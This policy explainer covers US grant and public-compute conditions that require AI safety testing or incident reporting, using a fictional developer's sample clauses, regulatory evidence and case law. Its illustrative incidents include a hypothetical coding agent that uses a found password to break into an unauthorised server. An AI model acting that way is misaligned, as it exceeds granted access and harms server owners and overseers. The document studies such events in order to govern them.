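# Conditions on government compute and research grants that require AI safety testing or incident reporting

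## What a funding condition is and what it can be attached to

Governments support much AI research and development by awarding grants, allocating time on supercomputers, providing credits for commercial cloud services and letting companies build data centres on public land. A funding condition is a duty that a company, university or laboratory accepts in exchange for one of these resources. Most of these duties are routine, such as publishing results, keeping receipts and reporting annually. Two rarer ones concern the dangers of AI. One requires the recipient to run safety tests on a model it builds with public help, and the other requires it to tell the funder when an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Few known AI awards carry either duty, so much of the evidence on how they work comes from biosafety, clinical trials and cybersecurity.

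A safety test is a structured check for things an AI model can do, or tends to do, that could cause serious harm. For example, testers might place a coding agent, a program that uses an AI model to write and run software with little supervision, in a sealed copy of an office network and count how many planted security holes it can exploit unaided. This is a safety test because a criminal could use the same ability, whereas checking that the agent's code runs is ordinary quality control.

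An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes harm, or acts outside its authorised limits, though the exact definition depends on the clause. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to repair one program, and the agent finds a password in a file and uses it to log in to a server it was not authorised to access. This is an incident under the definition above even if nothing breaks, but a clause that covered only actual damage would exclude it.

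### What a government can give on terms

In the United States, the main rulebook for grants is the Office of Management and Budget's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2026), usually called the Uniform Guidance. Under it, a grant transfers money or something else of value for a public purpose authorised by law. A cooperative agreement does the same, except that the agency takes a substantial part in the work. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* distinguishes mandatory grants, where the statute settles who gets the money, from competitive grants, where the agency chooses the recipients and has more freedom to set its own conditions.

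An allocation of supercomputer time gives the recipient hours on a machine instead of cash. The usual unit for AI work is the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the type of chip on which developers train most large AI models. A cloud voucher is a credit or discount that the recipient uses with a commercial provider. Chinese cities run voucher schemes that cut the cost of computing by 40 to 50 per cent for AI start-ups and researchers, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024). A lease of public land is further removed from the AI model. The government supplies a site, perhaps with a power connection, and the developer pays for the building and the chips. The developer also decides what runs on those chips, so a testing requirement applies to its models only if the lease includes one.

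Public compute is computing power that a government pays for and allocates to chosen users, either on its own machines or through vouchers. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, sorts public compute schemes into four families. In generalist direct provision, the state builds large machines for many kinds of science, as the US Department of Energy does with its supercomputers. In AI-focused direct provision, the state provides machines designed for AI work, such as the UK's AI Research Resource. Decentralised provision spreads public support over a network of smaller data centres, which may be private, as in India's Open Cloud Compute. Market-based provision subsidises customers to use commercial firms' machines, as the IndiaAI mission does with its compute vouchers.

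The families differ in how much a funder with safety conditions can monitor and stop. A national laboratory that runs its own supercomputer can inspect job records and close an account the same day, while a ministry that pays for vouchers needs the cloud company's help to do either. Davies and Vipra point out that market-based provision gives public institutions less control over the infrastructure and over what users build with it. Programmes can also combine features of several families. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which Davies and Vipra class as AI-focused direct provision, combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in private contributions, and partnerships of that kind often include cloud credits.

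Safety conditions on public compute seem to be uncommon so far. Davies and Vipra include "safety requirements" in their list of common access conditions, but the list names no programme that imposes them, and their interviews suggested that the most frequent terms are open publication and the adoption of particular licences. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 briefing has a table of access conditions in China, the European Union, France, India, the UK and the United States. No entry mentions safety testing or incident reporting; the closest is a Chinese requirement to register large language models. Each entry is only a few words long, so the omission is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Davies and Vipra's recommendations, which present safety testing as something facilities could add with input from regulators and standards bodies.

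### Statutes, purchases and promises

Three other instruments can contain similar terms. A statute binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they have taken public money. A purchasing contract, such as one that contains the federal purchasing clause for AI, buys goods or services for the government's own use, whereas an award supports the recipient's work for a public purpose. A voluntary agreement, such as the testing agreements that some AI companies have signed with government institutes, gives the company no public resource in return, so the company has none to lose by leaving. A developer can decline an award, but once it accepts, the conditions bind it.

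### From the call to closeout

Grants.gov, the US government's portal for grant applicants, describes the stages of an award in *The Grant Lifecycle*. The agency plans a programme, publishes a call for proposals, collects and reviews applications, notifies the winners and settles the legal terms. The recipient then does the work and reports on it until closeout, when the agency confirms that the recipient has met every requirement. A safety condition can be added at nearly every stage, though on different terms.

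The call is the natural place to attach a condition, because applicants can then budget for it before they apply. The agency's terms are subject first to the programme's authorising statute and then to federal regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Within those limits, the agency should put award-specific terms in the call whenever practicable, and it must describe there the criteria it will use to judge the risk an applicant poses. In the review of competitive programmes that the Federation of American Scientists memo reports, only a handful of calls set any standard for the quality of the AI in a proposed project. The memo deals mostly with AI that recipients buy and use, such as facial recognition cameras in public housing, so it is only indirect evidence about awards for building models.

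An agency could ask for a testing plan at the application stage. However, agencies may collect application information only on forms that the Office of Management and Budget has approved, and the office authorises additional forms on a limited basis. A new AI safety questionnaire would first need that approval. The agency must also assess each applicant's risk before it makes an award, and it may attach specific conditions in response. The rules mention cybersecurity and fraud as examples of risks to weigh. They do not mention dangerous AI capabilities, but the list is open-ended.

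A funding condition becomes binding through the award document. A US agency can impose a legally binding requirement on a recipient only by making a rule after public notice and comment or by writing the requirement into the terms of the award, as far as statute and regulation permit. A statement on an agency's website that it "expects" responsible development is not legally binding. The agency can also require the recipient to sign a statement every year that it has met a condition. This self-certification is the cheapest way to follow up.

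An agency can add conditions after funding has begun, because it may revise its risk assessment at any time and the revision may justify new terms. For example, it can withhold permission to begin the next phase until it has seen evidence of acceptable performance. Before imposing such a condition, the agency must tell the recipient what the condition is, why it applies, what would lift it, how long the recipient has to meet it and how to ask for reconsideration. It must remove the condition promptly once the recipient meets it. Phase-by-phase approval seems well suited to AI training, which divides easily into phases. However, "acceptable performance" in a grant ordinarily refers to the project's goals, so an agency that means safety results would be wise to say so in the award.

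Recipients already have one duty that resembles incident reporting. They must notify the agency when a significant development that could affect the award occurs between scheduled reports. The examples in the rules are problems and delays that threaten the project's milestones, and good news such as finishing early. The duty might well not cover an AI agent that broke into a stranger's server while the project stayed on schedule. The rule also doesn't specify how many days recipients have to give notice.

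The final performance report is due within 120 days after the award period ends. An AI model may reach the public months later and stay in use for years, so a funder that wants test results or incident reports from that later period has to write a condition that still applies after the project ends.

The rules described above are those currently in force. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget proposed a sweeping rewrite of them, but an appropriations law signed in September bars the office from finalising it through 11 December 2026, as Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) explains.

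Allocations of computer time involve a shorter process, with terms set out in the call and a use policy. An early call from the NAIRR Pilot asked project leaders for brief updates after one month and three months and a three-page final report. In its 2026 slides, the pilot required that the research have an AI component and that recipients use their resources within 12 months. Users of ACCESS, a US programme that gives researchers time on shared computers, consent online to its *Acceptable Use Policy* and may lose access if they violate it. Public compute programmes can therefore already attach duties to allocations at low cost, but few of those duties concern safety.

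### The seven parts of a clause

A clause that asks for a test or a report has to settle seven things:

1. whom it binds
2. which activity it covers
3. the trigger, which is the fact that sets off the duty
4. the act it requires
5. who receives the result
6. the deadline
7. the consequence of breach

Existing policies show how loosely drafters can fill these in. Users of the National Research Platform, a shared computing service for researchers, agree to "immediately report any known or suspected security breach". Suspicion is enough to trigger a report, but the only deadline is "immediately", which two honest users could read as an hour or a week.

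A fictional recipient makes the parts easier to see. Osier is a small company. A public cluster has awarded it 500,000 GPU-hours, worth about $1 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, to train and release a coding agent. That is roughly what 1,000 chips deliver in three weeks of continuous running. Its award contains a testing clause:

> If Osier plans to release a coding agent trained wholly or partly with the awarded GPU-hours, it must run the funder's published tests of whether the agent can break into computer systems and send the full results to the funder's programme office at least 30 days before release. If Osier does not, the funder may refuse it new allocations for two years.

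It also contains a reporting clause:

> Osier must send the funder's incident desk a written account within 72 hours of learning that a coding agent trained wholly or partly with the awarded GPU-hours has caused harm, nearly caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. If Osier does not, the funder may suspend any unused GPU-hours.

| Part | Testing clause | Reporting clause |
|---|---|---|
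| Whom it binds | Osier | Osier |
| Activity it covers | Release of a coding agent trained wholly or partly with the awarded hours | Operation of such an agent, by anyone |
| Trigger | A plan to release | Learning of harm, near-harm or a breach of limits |
| Required act | Run the published break-in tests and send the full results | Send a written account |
| Who receives the result | Programme office | Incident desk |
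| Deadline | At least 30 days before release | 72 hours after learning of the event |
| Consequence of breach | No new allocations for two years | Suspension of unused hours |

Small changes in wording can greatly change what a condition covers. Without "wholly or partly", Osier could train a first version on the public cluster, finish it on rented machines and argue that the released agent was a different one. The clause binds only Osier, so if a larger firm buys the agent and runs it under another name, the reports may stop unless the sale contract requires the buyer to continue them.

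The two consequences differ because the clauses apply at different times. Osier will probably have used up its hours by the time it is ready to release its agent, so a threat to suspend them would have no effect. The testing clause therefore puts the next allocation at stake. The reporting clause gives Osier a strong reason to comply in the third month of the project but almost none once the hours are gone. The funder could fix this by releasing half the hours at the start and half after an interim test, much as a US grant agency can withhold the next phase of an award.

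The deadline in the reporting clause is a reporting clock, which has a length and a starting point. If the agent enters a stranger's server on 1 March and Osier first notices on 20 March, its report is due on 23 March. If the clock started at the event, the report would have been due on 4 March, before anyone at Osier knew of the intrusion. Starting the clock at discovery is fairer to the company, but it also means that a company doesn't have to report anything if it never reads its logs.

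## Requiring a test or a report without directing the developer's choices

Osier's testing clause requires it to run the break-in tests and send in the results. Even if the agent exploits every planted hole, Osier can release it after the 30 days without breaching the clause. The clause is therefore a process duty, which requires a step to be carried out whatever the result. An outcome duty requires a specified result or decision, such as withholding any agent that exploits more than ten of 40 planted holes.

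A funder usually knows less about a model than the people who built it, so it may want to learn about the risks without taking over the decision to release. The argument that process duties allow this runs as follows:

1. The duty names an act and not a result.
2. Whatever the test shows, the developer stays free to release, change or withdraw the model.
3. The developer may refuse the money, and the duty with it.
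4. So the funder gains information about the model without taking the decision about it.

The freedom to refuse an award matters because even a simple test uses the developer's staff and computing time. A government that ordered every company to run the test would be directing part of their work, whereas a recipient has agreed to run it in exchange for the award. In practice, any of the three premises can be false.

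### Who picks the test

Someone has to decide what the tests look for, and that choice can shape the product even if the funder never asks for a particular score. If Osier's funder publishes tests for breaking into computers but none for writing convincing scam emails, it has in effect declared one ability dangerous and ignored the other. Osier's engineers will then concentrate on the ability that the tests measure.

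The best reply is that every test depends on somebody's judgement of what is dangerous, and if the funder doesn't choose the test, the company that hopes to sell the agent will. By naming a test, the funder chooses a question the developer must answer, but the developer still decides how much weight to give the answer. The funder can also let Osier add its own tests and comment on the results. This reply works for a handful of tests but gets weaker as the list grows, because a list that takes a small company six months to work through would largely set its research agenda.

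### When a bad result costs as much as a ban

A developer may be legally free to release a model but have a strong financial reason not to. Suppose Osier expects to earn $400,000 from the agent and is counting on a second allocation worth $1 million. If the funder turns away companies that release an agent after a bad score, Osier would be giving up $1 million to earn $400,000. It will shelve the agent, just as it would under a ban. Publishing the score can have the same effect if customers see it and cancel their orders.

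Publicity is the easier problem, because customers who leave after reading an accurate score have made their own decision with better information. The funder can let the developer publish an explanation beside the score or keep the results confidential. Massachusetts chose confidentiality for the plans it requires factories to write for reducing toxic chemical use.

Renewal is harder, because the funder itself imposes the cost. The best answer is for the funder to base renewal on whether the recipient ran the tests properly and reported them in full, and to tell its reviewers to disregard the scores. This also protects the quality of the information. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) shows why a firm that expects to pay for what it finds may choose not to look. In the paper's example, a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that a planning exercise will uncover something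 worth $1 million to it, so the exercise is worth up to $100,000. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the exercise will uncover a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million on it, the expected value drops to minus $100,000 and the firm doesn't plan. Osier can't skip a required test so easily, but it could run the test half-heartedly, using a badly configured agent that fails tasks it could otherwise do.

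A funder that promises to disregard test scores may still fail to do so when the results are alarming. An official who has read that an agent can break into hospital networks is unlikely to ignore that when deciding whether to fund its successor. A funder that intends to weigh results at renewal should say so in the call for applications, and applicants should then treat the clause as a duty to achieve acceptable results, with the penalty delayed until renewal.

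### Whether the recipient can refuse

A frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the current highest level of capability) can turn down a public allocation and rent chips elsewhere. Because a university group that needs 500,000 GPU-hours and doesn't have $1 million lacks that option, its signature on the award is weak evidence that it finds the terms acceptable.

The best reply is that the group would have no compute at all without the programme, so the offer only adds an option. This is convincing for a first award, but much less so once the group has spent a year on a model that only the public cluster can finish, because a new condition then puts at risk something the group already has.

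Funders can reduce the pressure on applicants who have no other source of funding or compute by stating the conditions in the call for proposals, not changing them during the project, and keeping the duties light for small awards. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues proposed tiered access, under which users of larger amounts of public compute would have to demonstrate responsible use or accept outside scrutiny. A two-day test is a modest demand even on a group that had no alternative, but a year of outside supervision would need better justification than the group's agreement to the terms.

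### From notifying the funder to stopping the release

The duties that a funder might impose run from mild to severe. The table applies each one to Osier, starting with the least directive.

| Duty | What Osier would have to do | What Osier would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the funder | Say that it is training a coding agent and when it plans to release it | Whether to test the agent at all |
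| Run tests of its own choice | Test for dangerous abilities and report the results | Which tests to run and how to respond |
| Follow its own written safety plan | Write down how it will find and handle risks, then do so | What the plan says |
| Admit outside testers | Give them access to the agent before release | How to respond to their findings |
| Meet a threshold | Get the agent down to ten planted holes or fewer | How to get there |
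| Stop on failure | Withhold the agent while it exploits more than ten | Whether to fix the agent or abandon it |

A process duty usually becomes an outcome duty when the clause adds a threshold for the test result. One way to check a clause is to compare two developers who run the same test, one with a reassuring result and one with an alarming result. The clause is a process duty if both may still do the same things with their models, and an outcome duty if the alarming result takes away an option. A requirement to send a longer report after a bad score is a process duty, because the developer can still release the model.

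The written safety plan can start to direct the developer's choices earlier. Suppose Osier commits in its plan to withhold any agent that exploits more than ten holes. Once the award obliges Osier to follow the plan, it cannot release an agent that exceeds that limit, even though Osier chose the number. This gives the company a reason to write a vaguer plan. Massachusetts avoided this problem by requiring factories to write their plans but not to carry them out. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80 per cent of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

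Approval regulation is stricter than anything in the table, because a company may not release a product until a regulator explicitly approves it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a version for the most capable AI models, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. The developer would need permission before training. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The proposal's main difficulties include writing a list complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready and designing experiments that reliably show it. A funder that sets a threshold score has a smaller version of the same problem, because it has to know which score is safe, which it would not need to know if it only asked for the score.

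### Management-based regulation

Regulators of food, chemicals and workplaces have long required firms to identify their hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, in many cases, monitor whether the plan works. Each firm chooses how to control its hazards. Coglianese and Lazer call this approach management-based regulation.

The two traditional alternatives are technology standards, which specify the equipment or methods a firm must use, and performance standards, which set a required result but let the firm choose how to achieve it. In a meat plant, a technology standard might specify the refrigerators, while a performance standard might cap the amount of salmonella in samples. The management-based rule for meat plants, hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), requires each plant to identify the steps at which it can control contamination, set a limit for each step, keep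 records and correct lapses.

The best approach depends largely on how easily the government can measure the result and how similar the firms are. Performance standards suit results that are easy to measure. Technology standards suit firms that work in similar ways with stable technology. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when the result is hard to measure and the firms differ.

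In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI fits that description, because models vary widely, change quickly and can cause harms that an outsider would struggle to define or monitor. They would have developers document what could go wrong and open their records to audit, and might also require adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also accept fixed rules for well-understood risks, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when a user asks how to harm themselves. A funding programme may be able to use more fixed rules than a general law can. For example, ten companies building coding agents on one cluster are probably similar enough to take the same tests.

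A duty to plan or test changes a firm's behaviour only if the firm has some reason to act on what it learns. Coglianese and Lazer find that a planning duty is enough by itself when the firm benefits from acting on its plan. Otherwise the government must also make the firm carry out the plan, and they think firms that have to be pushed both to plan and to act are probably the most common kind. Osier would quickly repair an agent that deleted its customers' files, because otherwise the customers would leave. It has less to gain from repairing one that helps criminals rob strangers. If a clause required only a test and a report, the funder would learn about that second danger, but Osier might do nothing to reduce it.

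### Evidence from pollution, food and workplaces

The best evidence that planning duties can work comes from pollution control. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 US manufacturing plants to study toxic-chemical planning rules that 14 states adopted in the 1990s. Plants under the rules cut total toxic releases more than other plants did and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which also uses differences between states, found that pollution-prevention programmes can affect toxic releases.

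Comparisons with places that lack a similar law are better evidence of a law's effect than before-and-after figures. Massachusetts credited its planning law with part of a 41 per cent fall in firms' use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states without a comparable law also cut their toxic emissions by more than the national average.

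The early food safety record is mixed. Salmonella became roughly 10 to 60 per cent less common in US meat and poultry after HACCP began, depending on the product, but those figures do not separate the rule's effect from other causes. When the Department of Agriculture closely examined 47 plants in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44. The rule was meant to make plants think through their hazards, but 42 of those 44 had incomplete hazard analyses.

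California's experience suggests why paperwork alone achieves little. Since 1991 the state has required employers to run an injury-prevention programme. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012) used inspection and injury data to assess the requirement, and found that injuries fell only at businesses that inspectors had cited for specific failures, such as not training workers or not investigating injuries. Injury rates at those businesses fell by at least 20 per cent over the next two years, according to Safety+Health's *California’s IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers*. Mendeloff told Medical Xpress (2012) that the effects were "real, but not very large", and thought they were not larger mainly because inspectors often read the employer's written document and went no further.

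An AI funder that only files the reports it receives should expect the same disappointment, but it could instead read the test logs or rerun a few of the tests. The comparison with these fields is loose because their rules were laws, not terms of an award. Pollution regulators could also count pounds of chemicals, while nobody has a similar count of the break-ins that a safety test prevented, so a funder may find it hard to tell whether its clause worked.

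### Four hard cases

A funder may require its own test, as Osier's does. Osier may release the agent whatever the score, so this is still a process duty. A common test also lets the funder compare recipients and stops each from choosing a test that makes its model look good. But a developer may know a better test. The US Food and Drug Administration faced a similar problem with seafood hazards. It published detailed guidance but let processors use other controls if they could show scientifically that these were equally safe. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may come to treat such guidance as binding. An AI funder should name a few tests, accept others that are scientifically shown to be equivalent, and employ someone able to judge them.

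A clause may also require the developer to wait until the funder has read its report. This remains a process duty only if the wait has a fixed end and the funder has no power of refusal. If the wait ends automatically after 30 days, the developer loses a month but still decides whether to release. If it ends only when an official signs, the funder can block the release by doing nothing, even without any bad intent. Officials in the Department of Agriculture's two largest inspection offices, for example, estimated that they might need up to five more years to review all the HACCP plans in their areas. A time limit doesn't remove the problem if the funder can still refuse. The US drug law of 1938 gave regulators 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and *Certified Safe* treats that law as an early form of approval regulation.

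A required security standard for model weights can restrict the developer more than either of those clauses, even though it looks routine. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A rule that the developer must encrypt the weights and limit access to named staff is a technology standard, a rule that the weights must not be stolen is a performance standard, and neither is a process duty. A standard with no end date also forbids the developer to publish the weights, which is how many researchers release their work. A funder can avoid that by making the standard lapse when the developer decides to publish. Until then, a short list of fixed measures is reasonable, because storing a file safely varies much less from case to case than judging a model's dangers. For anything more elaborate, the funder could require a written security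 plan and audit it.

The last case is a duty that covers models the award did not pay for. Suppose a company with 20 models accepts Osier's allocation and must test all 20. Each test is still a process duty, since the company may release every model whatever the scores. But the duty is out of proportion to the award, because $1 million of compute for one project gives the funder information about the whole company. Firms with other sources of compute will probably decline, so the duty will fall on those that can't. There is an argument for covering some unfunded models, because a developer could otherwise do its riskiest work on its own machines and bring only the harmless part to the public cluster. Whether the US Constitution permits such a condition is a separate question from how to design it. The duty should cover the funded model, later versions built from it and any other model that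 the funded one needs in order to run. If Osier's agent sends its hardest problems to a larger model that Osier trained privately, the tests should cover the two working together, but not the company's unrelated translation software.

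## Legal limits on what a funder may require

A US agency could put Osier's testing clause into an award only if Congress had given it the power to do so and the clause complied with the Constitution, which restricts what a government may demand in return for its money. The leading cases concern highways, health care, military recruiting and HIV programmes, so applying them to AI clauses takes some inference. Other jurisdictions have their own rules. The ethics terms in European Union research grants, for example, rest on EU legislation.

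### Authority from Congress

Agencies spend money that Congress appropriates for purposes it sets. Under the Office of Management and Budget's Uniform Guidance, an agency may add requirements to the standard ones only if a statute, regulation or executive order specifically requires them or the guidance allows them, as it does for terms specific to an award. A programme's goals must be consistent with its authorising statute, and any specific condition must be consistent with the programme's design, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile.

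An agency can require safety tests even if the statute funding the grant doesn't mention them. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, the statutes behind competitive grants leave agencies to add more specific policies. But a condition still has to serve the purpose for which Congress provided the money. Break-in tests would easily meet that requirement if Congress had funded Osier's cluster to make software more secure. If the money were for improving weather forecasts, the agency could defend a test of whether a forecasting model fails dangerously, but it would struggle to justify break-in tests.

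The guidance lists executive orders among the sources of extra requirements, but a president cannot use one to give an agency a power over spending that Congress has withheld.

The guidance also has gaps that matter for AI. It covers universities, non-profits and state governments by default, but covers companies only where an agency's regulations or a programme's statute extend it to them. Agencies can also add their own rules. The Department of Energy's *§ 910.372 Special award conditions*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists a change of control among the events that may call for new conditions. An agency with such a rule could respond if a larger firm bought Osier. The guidance's chapters on award terms and remedies apply only to grants and cooperative agreements. An allocation of computer time may be neither, so a public cluster should write its remedies into the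 user agreement.

### Remedies and termination

An agency that finds a breach should start with specific conditions, such as closer monitoring, which eCFR's *§ 200.339 Remedies for noncompliance* allows it to impose. If those cannot fix the problem, the agency may withhold payments until the recipient fixes it, refuse to cover the costs of the activity involved, suspend or end the award, or withhold further money for the same project or programme. It may also begin debarment proceedings, which can exclude a recipient from federal awards generally. The penalty in Osier's testing clause is a two-year ban on new allocations. That fits the rule if the ban covers one programme, but a ban on awards from every agency would require debarment. A recipient that falsely certifies compliance also risks liability under the False Claims Act.

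Under eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination*, an agency may end an award if the recipient broke its terms or, as far as the law and the award's terms allow, if the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The award must state every ground for termination clearly. When an agency ends an award early for a material breach, it must record that in SAM.gov, the database that agencies check before making awards, but only after the recipient has exhausted its objections or let 30 days pass without announcing an appeal. For a company that hopes to win more public money, this record could do more harm than losing the compute hours.

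The reference to agency priorities makes awards insecure. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Trump administration has ended awards worth billions of dollars, often because they did not match its policies. A project to develop safety tests could lose its funding the same way after a change of government. If an agency ended Osier's award halfway through training, Osier could argue that its testing duty had ended too, so the award should specify which duties survive termination.

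### The stalled rewrite of the grant rules

The Uniform Guidance currently binds grant recipients only through each agency's own regulations (National Law Review, *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, 2026). At least 35 departments and agencies have adopted it that way. In May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget proposed a rewrite that would make the text binding directly and apply later amendments across the government at once.

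The proposed changes to 2 C.F.R. Part 200 would also give political leaders more control. Senior appointees would check proposed awards against the president's priorities. Mondaq's *Proposed 2 C.F.R. Part 200 Changes* (2026) reports that an agency could end an award if it judged that this served its own interest, as far as the law permits, and could suspend one for up to 90 days. The Office of Management and Budget justifies the changes in the Federal Register's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) by stating that grant spending has grown enormously while the rules for overseeing it remain deficient. A comment letter on the California Attorney General's website (2026) objects that the office violates the separation of powers by imposing sweeping conditions across the government.

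Under the rewrite, an administration that wanted AI safety tests could spread them across agencies more quickly. One that saw them as a burden could have its appointees reject proposals that included them, or end awards already made.

Section 157 of the September stopgap spending law freezes the rewrite of the grant rules, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). In early December, with the law about to expire, Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the budget office was preparing for another stopgap lasting until 31 March.

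Some agencies may be trying to apply the frozen rule's terms despite the freeze. Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports that more than 100 organisations told Congress in November that the National Science Foundation had proposed a rule mirroring the frozen one, and that the Department of Energy and NASA had tried to put parts of the frozen rule into their grant policies. The Department of Energy's policies matter a good deal for AI because of its supercomputers.

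### When the funder helps to run the tests

A funder that wants its own staff to help test Osier's agent has to choose the right kind of award. Under the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, the agency's main purpose determines whether the arrangement is a purchase or an award. An award is a cooperative agreement rather than a grant if the agency expects "substantial involvement" in carrying out the work.

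The Uniform Guidance sets no number of hours or meetings at which an agency's involvement becomes substantial. A grant allows ordinary oversight, such as reading test reports and asking questions about them. If the agency's engineers will design tests with Osier's engineers as the agent develops, or run half of the tests on government machines, the agency should use a cooperative agreement from the start. It should probably also use one if officials will review the results after every phase of training and decide whether the next may begin. An agency can withhold permission for the next phase under an ordinary grant too, but the rules provide for that as a response to a risk or a poor record.

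A cooperative agreement gives the agency a bigger role in the project but no new power from Congress, so the agency still needs authority for each duty it imposes. This role also weakens the claim that Osier makes its own decisions, because an official who has spent six months testing an agent alongside its developers will find it hard to stay neutral about whether they release it.

If a security agency paid Osier mainly to learn how well AI agents can break into networks, it would be buying information for its own use and should sign a purchasing contract. Federal laboratories can also use a cooperative research and development agreement, which is separate from a cooperative agreement under the Uniform Guidance. A laboratory could sign a research and development agreement of this kind with Osier for the testing while another agency supplied the compute.

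### Conditions on states

Some recipients of federal money for AI are states or state universities, and the Constitution protects states from some kinds of federal pressure. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court held that Congress may attach conditions to grants to states if it spends for the general welfare, states the condition unambiguously, connects it to a federal interest in the programme and does not lead states to act unconstitutionally. The drinking-age condition met this test because it related to safe travel on the roads that the money paid for. The Court added that financial pressure could become compulsion, but found that withholding 5 per cent was only mild encouragement.

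In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found that a funding condition in the Affordable Care Act unconstitutionally compelled states to extend Medicaid to more people. States that refused stood to lose all their federal Medicaid money, including what they already received. That money came to more than 10 per cent of a typical state's budget, whereas South Dakota had risked losing less than half of one per cent of its budget in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987).

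A state university that would lose one compute allocation if it skipped a safety test is much closer to South Dakota's position. A threat to cut off all its federal research money over one untested model would be harder to defend. Clear wording also matters for private recipients. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Court applied the same notice principle to a physiotherapy provider. A duty to "test models responsibly" could fail for vagueness, while Osier's clause at least specifies which tests the company must run and when it must report.

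### Speech, conduct and the edge of the programme

A private company cannot claim the protection that states have against federal pressure, but it has a First Amendment right to free speech. Because test results and incident reports consist of words, a developer can argue that requiring them compels it to speak.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the US Supreme Court upheld rules that barred federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one. The Court reasoned that the rules limited only what the government's programme would pay for, because grantees could still do both outside the funded project, with separate money and facilities.

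In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the US Supreme Court struck down a requirement that organisations receiving federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court reasoned that a group cannot hold one belief when it spends public money and another in the rest of its work. The government may set conditions that define the funded programme, but it may not use them to control what the recipient says outside it. The requirement was unconstitutional even though the organisations could have declined the money.

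The Court admitted that this line is hard to draw, because a government can describe its programme so broadly that almost any condition falls inside it. For example, a funder could claim that its programme was "safe AI in general" and therefore covered every model Osier owns. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the government was simply choosing partners who shared its aims, as any funder does.

Funders have more freedom to set conditions on conduct than on speech. *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) concerned a law that cut off federal funds to universities whose law schools denied military recruiters the access they gave to other employers. The Court upheld the law unanimously, although the duty went well beyond any funded project. The law governed what schools did, and the speech involved, such as emails announcing a recruiter's visit, was incidental. Congress could also have directly ordered the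 schools to admit recruiters, so it could make that access a condition of funding.

### Four clauses under these rules

A duty to test the funded model is the legally safest of the four conditions. Running a test is conduct rather than speech, and a report of the results describes work that the public paid for, as ordinary grant reports do. A developer's strongest objection would be that the programme's statute doesn't authorise the agency to impose the duty.

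A duty to test all of the developer's models is legally much riskier. *FAIR* offers some support, because Congress could probably require testing directly under its power over interstate commerce if the company sells AI nationwide, and so could probably make testing a condition of funding. An agency acting alone would need authority from the programme's statute, which it probably lacks if the statute only provides for research projects. Reports on the unfunded models would also be speech outside the programme. The agency could answer that the 2013 case concerned a forced statement of belief, whereas a test score is a fact. A court might accept that answer if Congress had written the duty into law, but probably not if an agency had added it to its terms.

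Requirements to report incidents confidentially are easier to defend. Companies already have to tell regulators about injuries, crashes and chemical spills, and a private report does not force the developer to speak publicly. Osier's reporting clause also covers only agents trained with the awarded hours. But the funder must be able to keep the reports confidential. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request agency records but exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption applies at least where a company customarily keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An AI funder should write that assurance into the award.

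The hardest clause to defend is one that requires the developer to publish a risk statement. A developer could object that the government is making it deliver a message on which experts disagree, and some lower-court precedents support this objection. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC struck down a rule requiring companies to declare that certain products had not been found free of minerals that finance war in Central Africa. The companies objected that the label implied moral guilt. A developer forced to announce that its model "poses a severe risk to the public" could make much the same objection.

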